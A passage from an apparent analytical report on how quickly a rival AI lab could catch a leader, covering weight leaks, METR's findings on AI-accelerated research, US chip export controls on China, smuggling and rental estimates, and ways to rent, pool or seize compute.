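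Under Gan's equations, the 1.7% follower would need about 20 months to catch a halted leader without leaks, eight months more than with them. Also without leaks, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 11 months, and one with a quarter would need eight months. More hardware can therefore make up for fewer leaks, and vice versa, as long as the leader has stopped.

Gan also tests ways for a leader's government to lengthen the 12 months. Halving the leaks adds 2.9 months, whereas halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. Directly slowing the follower's own research by 25% adds 1.5. Restricting growth looks weak partly because the follower keeps all the chips it already has and the restriction takes time to have an effect.

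Gan assumed some of the model's parameters and fitted the rest to a scenario, so none of these numbers is a measurement. Small changes to the assumptions also affect the results a lot. In a simplified version of the model with the same catch-up time, leaks supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the lag is four months, but only 58% if it is eight.

A follower may also be able to use the leader's model without stealing it. Parker Whitfill, who worked with Wu on the estimates above, has argued that this undermines the idea that self-improving AI would lock in a lead. Suppose a leader builds a model that helps build a better one, which helps build a third. A fast follower could skip the first two, use the third to do its research and build the fourth itself. It would then be ahead, having spent far less than the leader on research.

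This is a serious objection when two labs have similar hardware. With two thirds of the leader's compute and an elasticity of 0.5, a follower starting from the same model would progress at 82% of the leader's pace, so a good idea or a pause by the leader could put the follower ahead. The objection is much weaker when the leader has ten times as many chips. The leader also has the third model already and is using it to build the fourth. The follower's savings on research would help only if it could turn them into compute soon enough.

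Even so, renting the leader's model would be valuable. In the 18-month example above, suppose the follower could always use the leader's latest model as its researcher but still had to build its own models on its own chips. It would then move at 32% of the leader's pace throughout, instead of slowing to about 4%. When the leader finished, the follower would have covered 32% of the distance instead of 15%, and its lag would be under six months instead of ten. Renting would also move some of the work onto the leader's hardware, where the copies would run.

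The leader could respond by keeping its best model to itself. It might sell a weaker general model, a very capable model for a narrow job, or only the products its AI makes. It could also limit how much each customer uses, which would hurt a rival that needed thousands of AI researchers more than an ordinary customer. Holding models back would reduce the revenue that helps pay for the chips, but labs already do it to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell.

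A follower that steals the leader's weights can run them without permission, but it gets only the model that existed at the time of the theft. A paying customer may get each new model, but only for as long as the leader allows it. To keep up over several years, the follower would probably do better with continuing access to models slightly behind the leader's best than with one stolen copy of the best model.

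### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

After an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The main evidence is that Anthropic's version of an index combining scores from many tests has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

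*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and that adding models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for this question. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible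 that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

If compute limits research, doubling overall progress would take about ten times as much research labour, by the rough estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Part of a model's improvement comes from extra training compute, which AI researchers don't directly increase, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally, research labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra goes up to ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

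Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The two figures are consistent, which slightly favours an elasticity near one half for human researchers. But people's guesses about their own productivity are weak evidence, and Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute didn't grow unusually fast at the same time.

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably did add research compute because of AI. If AI makes each researcher four times as productive, a sensible lab will want about four times as much compute to test the extra ideas. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli divides METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for extra research compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained. This split is inferred from what Anthropic had reason to do, rather than from a record of what it did. It also assumes that compute doesn't get more expensive as the lab uses more of it. If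 it does, Anthropic would have added less, and AI's share would be larger. Still, the idea is plausible, because Anthropic's total compute grew almost sixfold in 2025.

METR's public findings don't rule out the lab with fewer chips falling behind again. Lorica reports that the evaluators are confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but a lab can increase its experiment compute without training its main models on more chips. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic can rent more chips when it needs them, as it did with Colossus 1, so that finding is poor evidence about a lab that can't.

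Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab makes progress four times as fast if its AI makes its researchers four times as productive and it also quadruples its research compute. A follower that stole the same AI but couldn't add chips would progress only 2.1 times as fast as it did before. METR's assessment can't be used to check the second figure, because METR studied one lab with plenty of hardware. The best test would be to give the same model to a lab with far fewer chips and see how quickly that lab improved.

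## How much hardware do export controls keep from Chinese labs?

Unlike Anthropic, Chinese labs often can't rent more chips when they need them, even if they have the money. According to *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can spend on compute. The main reason is American export controls, which limit what Chinese companies can buy and make and, since November 2026, what they can rent abroad.

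### What the controls cover

The oldest controls cover finished chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on processing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. As ChinaTalk recounts, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as its best chips but had slower connections. Chinese companies bought nearly 240,000 of them before the US restricted them too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the processing speed of the H200, which Nvidia was selling elsewhere. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales ended in April 2025.

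Other controls make it harder for China to produce its own chips. The best AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three non-Chinese companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply Nvidia's HBM, and the US has restricted HBM sales to China since the end of 2024.

The US also restricts sales of the machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold advantage until at least 2030. Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC's output through another company.

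Until November 2026, a Chinese lab that couldn't buy an H100 chip could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

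### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

The US partly reversed course in January 2026, when it began to consider individual applications to sell H200s to China. An H200 is as fast as an H100 and has about 40% more memory bandwidth. Under the new rule, published in the Federal Register, a seller could send China at most half as many units of a product as it sold to US customers. Buyers also had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

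Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted the imports because it wants China to depend less on American technology. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China. It did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

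The chips in Hong Kong total about 600,000 H100e, equal to two thirds of the compute Huawei is likely to produce in 2026 and more than seven times the capacity of its Horinger campus. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips seem to have passed the main American barrier already. Beijing could probably get them into mainland data centres within months if it wanted to, so part of China's shortage is its own government's choice.

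### The rule on overseas data centres

On 19 November 2026 the US closed off much of Chinese companies' access to rented computing power overseas. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers computing power for companies with a Chinese parent and companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts serving such customers on that scale.

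The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. Meta used 21 times that many H100s to train Llama 3 405B.

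The limit applies to a single site or to a group of linked sites that share work, so a Chinese lab might still be able to rent small amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites. These would be nearly useless for a big training run but could run models for customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts. BIS may find this exemption hard to police, because the same chips can run a language model.

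Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up somewhere else. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, and is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy more Nvidia chips, but less so to one that already has all it wants.

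The rule had effects within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access more broadly, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

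### How many chips can Huawei make?

If Chinese labs can't buy or rent enough American chips, they need Chinese ones, and most of those come from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have about as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips that year, with as much compute as 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips, each with six to seven times the compute, for a total about 26 times as large. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei produces only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

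The tightest limit on Huawei's production at the moment is memory, and most of its HBM this year is foreign:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, for reading prompts | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM |
| Ascend 950DT, for writing text | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT, for writing text | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

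Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, just before the controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile in 2026. Without the stockpile or smuggled memory, Huawei could have made only about 990,000 chips this year, three quarters of them the version with slow memory. Together, those chips would have been equivalent to roughly 500,000 Nvidia H100s.

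In later years Huawei will depend much more on CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. CXMT used about 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and forecasts put it at 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these forecasts to work out how much compute Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM, and why Nvidia would still produce more:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
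|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the two multiplied) | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Huawei would catch up a lot on memory, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much that Nvidia's total compute advantage would only halve. In 2028, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about one million H100s, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

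These figures are a low estimate of Huawei's output because they leave out smuggled HBM and chips that use slower memory. But plausible amounts of smuggling wouldn't close much of the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that China's memory makers expand enormously and devote 30% of their capacity to HBM. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in a year. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028, but close to all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. The estimate is very rough because it depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't announced.

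Huawei's plans are more ambitious. It intends to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. To make up for the weakness of each chip, it also plans to link 8,192 of them into one system by the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later. From 2030, it plans to stack layers of processing circuits in its AI chips to get around the limits of its chip-printing machines. China has long experience in assembling chips, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for stacking two layers.

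Stacking chips might eventually help Huawei close the gap, but probably not this decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell stacked chips in 2028, two years before Huawei, with much denser circuits in each layer. Stacking large, hot AI chips is also much harder than stacking the small phone chips Huawei is practising on.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

Critics argue that export controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips seemed to arrive faster as the controls tightened. Those chips now run popular models and are starting to train some, and developers increasingly adapt their models to the chips.

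Epoch AI describes how a shift to Huawei's chips could reinforce itself. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading labs have pushed its chips to their limits for years and exposed problems. If Chinese labs have to use Huawei's chips, Huawei will get the same kind of help. Chinese labs also publish more of their model designs than American labs, which makes it easier for Huawei to build chips that suit them.

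The argument is convincing for software and for the number of labs willing to buy Chinese chips. It is weaker for production, since Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. More orders from DeepSeek don't help CXMT make more HBM or SMIC get better lithography machines.

Beijing's response to the H200 also suggests that easing the controls now wouldn't undo the effect. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect the market for Chinese ones. The earlier controls may well have helped persuade Beijing to pursue self-reliance, but it now seems committed to it whatever the US does.

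### How much gets through anyway?

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China's total compute has four parts, and more than half of the total is smuggled or rented:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

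Grunewald (2026) similarly concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's compute. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that if China used even a modest share of American cloud computing, it could already be raising its compute by over 60%. By ChinaTalk's figures, renting raises China's compute by 56%.

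ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on the compute that China's AI models would need, also came to 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure depends on an assumption about how busy the chips were. ChinaTalk calculated that China needed at least 558,000 H100e, then assumed that its chips were busy only 20% of the time. At 40%, the total would be about 1.4 million.

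The figure for smuggling is especially uncertain because one more big case could raise it. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at Supermicro, a server maker, to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that far more restricted Nvidia chips have got through, over 1.5 gigawatts in total. That would be between 1.0 and 1.8 million H100e, depending on the mix of chips. Their figure is more recent than ChinaTalk's, so it probably includes most of a year's extra smuggling, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

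Most of the evidence from Nanos and colleagues is private, but some comes from public trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts the country where a server was made, while Taiwan counts the country it ships the server to, so servers that travel through Malaysia or Indonesia would produce this kind of mismatch. Many of them could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the ones that came through those two countries cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If all of it was for Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought computing power equal to about 550,000 H100 chips.

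Smuggling and renting can also involve the same companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, according to Grunewald. American authorities are investigating whether it also sent some of the servers to China.

Chinese labs may be able to use rented chips for large training runs. Training mainly needs fast connections between the chips, which a single large site in Malaysia has, and the researchers can work from Beijing. ChinaTalk doubts that this is practical because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a bigger difficulty is that China's rented chips are spread over many sites and countries. Smuggled chips have a different problem, since Nvidia won't repair them.

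Estimating how much hardware the controls have kept from China requires guessing what it would have bought without them. If Chinese companies would have had a sixth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, in line with China's share of the world economy, they would have had 3.3 million H100e. They had about 1.4 million from legal purchases and Chinese factories, and smuggling and renting raised this to 2.8 million. On this guess, the controls would have kept nearly two million H100e from Chinese companies, but smuggling and renting offset about three quarters of that loss. If China would have had a quarter of the world's compute, they offset about 40%.

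The controls probably matter much more now. A sixth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 3.8 million H100e. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, so Chinese chipmakers together will produce perhaps 1.1 million. Even with several hundred thousand more from smuggling, the 2026 shortfall would be larger than the shortfall from all earlier years combined.

### A smaller gap for running models

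These comparisons all count processing speed. China is less far behind in memory bandwidth, which usually matters more when a model writes text.

The H20 is the clearest example of how a chip's value depends on whether it is measured by processing speed or memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100e, based on processing speed. But an H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from memory, slightly more than an H100, so by bandwidth they are worth about 1.8 million H100s. The US limited processing speed to hold China back. This worked for training, but it still let China buy a chip that was arguably better than the H100 for running models.

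Huawei's chips follow the same pattern to a lesser degree, trailing Nvidia's by less in bandwidth than in compute. The 1.5 million Huawei chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 have as much combined bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s, while Nvidia's have as much as about 20 million. Nvidia leads about 18-fold in bandwidth and 26-fold in compute. Bandwidth improves more slowly than processing speed, so being several years behind sets Huawei back less in bandwidth. Huawei's best chip may match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar if it sells for the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes.

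For training, though, the H100e figures probably overstate the usefulness of Huawei's chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time idle. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs now use more domestic chips, but still prefer Nvidia's when they can get them.

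Stolen weights would help a Chinese lab more than stolen algorithms would, because the lab could skip training, the job its hardware is least suited to, at least until it tried to improve the model.

### The gap over months and over years

Export controls mainly limit the supply of new chips. They can't remove the chips China already has, although the US may be able to cut off much of the hardware that Chinese labs rent overseas within months.

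There may be about 3.2 million H100e inside China by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's figures imply 1.8 million at the end of 2025. Chinese production would add 1.1 million during 2026, and smuggling would add another 300,000 if it continued at the 2025 rate. Including the H200s in Hong Kong would raise the total to 3.8 million, and also including the chips that Chinese companies were renting abroad in 2025 would raise it to 4.8 million. The difference between 3.2 and 4.8 million depends mostly on decisions in Washington and Beijing that could take effect within a few months.

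China's total was larger than any American lab's at the end of 2025, but even the higher figure is probably less than at least one of them has now. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and would have had about seven million a year later if its compute kept growing fourfold a year. Each Chinese lab also controls only part of China's total. A lab with a fifth of the 4.8 million would have about a seventh of that seven million.

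The gap will probably widen over the next few years. At the end of 2025 the rest of the world had about six times as much AI compute as China. If China keeps all of the 4.8 million H100e and adds two million in each of the next two years, it would have about nine million at the end of 2028. Two million a year is twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. By the end of 2028 Nvidia alone will probably have produced over 150 million H100e since the start of 2026, so the rest of the world would have about twenty times as much compute as China.

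A change in policy could make the gap much smaller. If the US let Nvidia sell China half as many of its best chips as it sells at home, and Beijing allowed the imports, China could gain more compute in a year than Huawei is likely to produce by 2028. Without such a change, China's best hope of narrowing the gap is its memory industry, which probably won't be large enough to make much difference until around 2030.

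## How soon could a rival rent, pool, seize or build enough hardware?

Followers outside China have quicker ways to get hardware than waiting for a new industry to grow. The table lists the main ones, with rough time estimates based on the evidence below. The estimates assume the follower has the money.

| Option | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Moving its own chips from customers to research | Days to weeks | Lost revenue |
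| Renting chips | One to four months | Most chips already have a user |
| Pooling several companies' chips | Weeks to months | Trust, and chips that need different software |
| Government seizure or direction | Weeks to months | Courts, and noticing the problem in time |
| Buying new chips | Three months to a year | Other buyers are ahead in the queue |
| Building a large data centre | One to four years | Construction, power and cost |
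| Building chip factories | Several years | Scarce, specialised machines |

Today's followers are about four to eight months behind. If the leader needed only a few months to secure its position, a follower would have to rely mostly on the first four options, which all repurpose existing chips. A follower without the leader's weights would also need perhaps three months to train a model.

### Using chips that already exist

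A lab can stop serving customers and almost immediately use the same chips for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, so it could have doubled its research compute this way. If research speed grows with the square root of compute (an elasticity of one half), its research would have become about 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic would gain less from moving chips from serving customers to research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. If its chips are divided in the same proportion as this spending, moving all the chips that serve customers would add only 25% to its research compute and make research about 12% faster. Anthropic would also lose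 the revenue that pays for its chips.

Google has the most room to shift its existing chips to advanced AI. DeepMind probably used a little under half of Google's working chips at the end of 2025, and Dean expects Google to devote 90% to advanced AI by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Google's working chips were equivalent to around four million H100s in late 2025. Ninety percent of that would have been about 3.6 million, or 2.1 times what OpenAI had. But to reach 90%, Google would have to turn away many cloud customers.

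Renting takes a little longer. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 in May 2026, SpaceX phased in the capacity during May and June, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Google's deal with SpaceX was slower. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that SpaceX disclosed the deal on 5 June and had until 30 September to deliver, plus a one-month grace period.

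Spare chips are scarce. Rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic still got $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as saying this cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. SpaceXAI would have needed another 1.1 million H100e, about four times the capacity of Colossus 1, to match OpenAI at the end of 2025. If a superintelligence appeared, every follower would be looking for chips at the same time, and the leader could bid against them.

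Pooling could provide much more. If OpenAI had become the leader at the end of 2025, the other four large American labs would have had 4.4 million H100e between them, 2.5 times as much as OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic together would have had 1.6 times as much as OpenAI.

Chips are easiest to pool for work that splits into independent pieces. Labs that shared a stolen model could each run copies of it at their own sites and exchange the results. A joint training run would be harder because the sites are far apart and the labs use different chips. Anthropic's software spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but it took years to build, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The labs would also have to agree on who controls the resulting AI. No group of frontier labs seems to have tried pooling chips, so "weeks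 to months" is a guess.

A government could force them to cooperate. No government seems to have seized an AI data centre for another lab to use yet, but governments have seized other industries quickly. In April 1952 President Truman took control of most American steel mills overnight to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful eight weeks later, but a similar ruling could come too late to matter in a race that lasts a few months. However, the mills kept their managers and went on making steel, while a seized data centre would have to start running another lab's software.

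Recent government action on AI has taken about three months to take effect. The November rule on Chinese rentals gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, about three months after breaking with the company over military uses of Claude. The department was changing suppliers by choice. Moving a whole lab onto unfamiliar hardware could easily take longer.

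### Buying and building more

New chips are usually in use three to six months after their maker sells them. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks.

Getting the chips is harder. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's, says that the industry is making them at close to full capacity. A follower in a hurry would have to persuade a manufacturer to put it ahead of another customer. That could gain it a lot of hardware. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

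A rival would also need a data center to house the chips. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. But xAI got its Colossus 1 data center running in 122 days, instead of the 24 months it had been told to expect, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It did so by using a former Electrolux factory, so a rival with a suitable empty building might need only four months.

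A rival building its own data centers would also need a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, a gigawatt would provide as much computing power as about 1.2 million H100 chips, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

New chip factories take years to build, but manufacturers can also use more of their existing factories for AI. Dean estimates that AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. High-bandwidth memory and *advanced packaging*, which joins the memory to the processor, are tighter limits. Dean expects the output of each to grow about 1.65-fold a year. After 2027, the factories would become the main limit, and growth in chip production would slow to about 1.25-fold a year.

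### Landlords who are also rivals

Renting lets a lab grow quickly, but someone else controls the data centers. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Forlini reports that Anthropic has also agreed to deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Google and SpaceX both train models that compete with Anthropic's. In May 2026, SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at the Colossus 2 data center, where Anthropic was also renting chips. Google also rents from SpaceX.

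If a rival rents chips to the leader, taking them back would weaken the leader and strengthen the rival. Suppose the leader uses two million H100e, including 500,000 rented from the rival, and the rival keeps one million for its own work. The leader then has twice as much compute as the rival. If the rival ends the lease and uses those chips itself, both have 1.5 million.

SpaceX can take back the chips it rents to Anthropic, but not immediately, because either side can end the contracts only after an initial period and with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the Colossus lease runs for 180 days and can be cancelled after that, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from Anthropic's filings that SpaceX could get its chips back in early April 2027 under one agreement and at the end of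 May under the other. Musk has said that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute becomes very scarce, but promised to give Anthropic time to adjust (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*).

A 90-day notice period could be far too long. In Dean's forecast, AI makes research on algorithms 50 times as fast in the third quarter of 2027. At that speed, a leader would do more than twelve years of ordinary research in those 90 days.

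A landlord could also break the contract. It controls the power supply and the network, so it could probably cut off a tenant within hours. The risk of being sued for damages might not deter it if it thought the tenant was about to become unstoppable. Musk has claimed a broader right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Fortune (2026) notes that the press release announcing the deal did not mention this right.

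But the chips' owner would first have to notice that the lab renting them was far ahead. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its suppliers may learn about its business and computing needs, and that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A sudden change in how a lab used its chips might hint at its lead, but a lab that kept its best model to itself could also look like any other busy customer.

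Labs that rent compute have some protection against being cut off. Anthropic rents from several companies, so no single landlord could shut it down. SpaceX could probably do the most damage, since it reportedly received about $5.0 billion from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, half of Anthropic's spending on compute. SpaceX probably supplied less than half of Anthropic's chips, because short-term compute costs more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and would lose money if they crippled it. A leader with a very profitable AI could also offer its landlords much higher rent.

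The American government could overcome some of these obstacles because it could order all four companies to act at once. It would still have to find out about the lead and decide to intervene before the leader could move its work elsewhere or talk officials out of it.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease chips for five years and partners will provide and run the data centres, but this won't make it independent soon. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments either depends on conditions, such as a partner's financing, or can be terminated, and that nearly all of that $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027. Even in Dean's forecast, the leading company uses about 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 but owns only about 6%, so it still rents more than two thirds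 of what it uses.

If a company that rents out chips, such as Google or SpaceX, became the leader, the same contracts would let it take chips back from its customers. That would give it more hardware and leave some of its closest rivals with less.

### When the leader has less hardware

So far, the leader has usually had more hardware than its followers, but a lab could build superintelligence first with a fairly small share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 9% of all the AI compute chipmakers had sold, Anthropic 6% and SpaceXAI 3%.

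Suppose a small country is six months ahead in AI and has 5% of the world's compute, while its main rival has 50%. If both sides used their chips equally well and the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute were one half, the rival would do research 3.2 times as fast and catch up in less than three months. With an elasticity of one, it would catch up in about three weeks.

However, the leader's AI would also be better at research. Dean estimates how much AI speeds up the leading company's research in each quarter of 2027:

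| Quarter of 2027 | Speed-up from AI | Advantage over a lab six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 times | – |
| Second | 10 times | – |
| Third | 50 times | 12.5 times |
| Fourth | 2,000 times | 200 times |

On these figures, a six-month lead in the second half of the year would more than make up for having a tenth of the rival's hardware, even with an elasticity of one. A three-month lead early in the year would not, because a lab three months ahead in the second quarter has an advantage of only 2.5 times, which is less than the rival gains from its extra chips.

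The speed-ups are guesses for a company with about a fifth of the world's compute. A leader with a twentieth would probably reach them later, if at all. But the example shows why a lead of the same number of months could matter little early in an intelligence explosion and a great deal near its peak.

A leader like this would have much more to fear from a leak, because its secrets would be its only advantage. A rival that stole its weights would have an equally good model and ten times the hardware.

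The leader might use its six-month lead to get more hardware. A superintelligence could probably earn a lot of money quickly by selling software, drug designs or advice, and the leader could spend it on renting chips or buying new ones. Whether this worked would depend on the sellers. ASML and TSMC have few or no competitors, so they could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the rival instead.

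The leader could try to buy such companies, hire away their staff, steal their designs or go directly to their suppliers, but none of these would be easy. Much of what ASML knows is probably in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection, and its suppliers took years to make the equipment it now uses. Still, ASML could safely refuse the leader's terms and wait only if it expected someone else to build an equally good AI soon. It would have much less reason to refuse if the leader could hold everyone else back for years.

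### Chips that don't exist yet

Over a few months, it matters most who has today's chips. Over a few years, it matters more who can buy new ones. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the share of the total after t years that doesn't exist today is:

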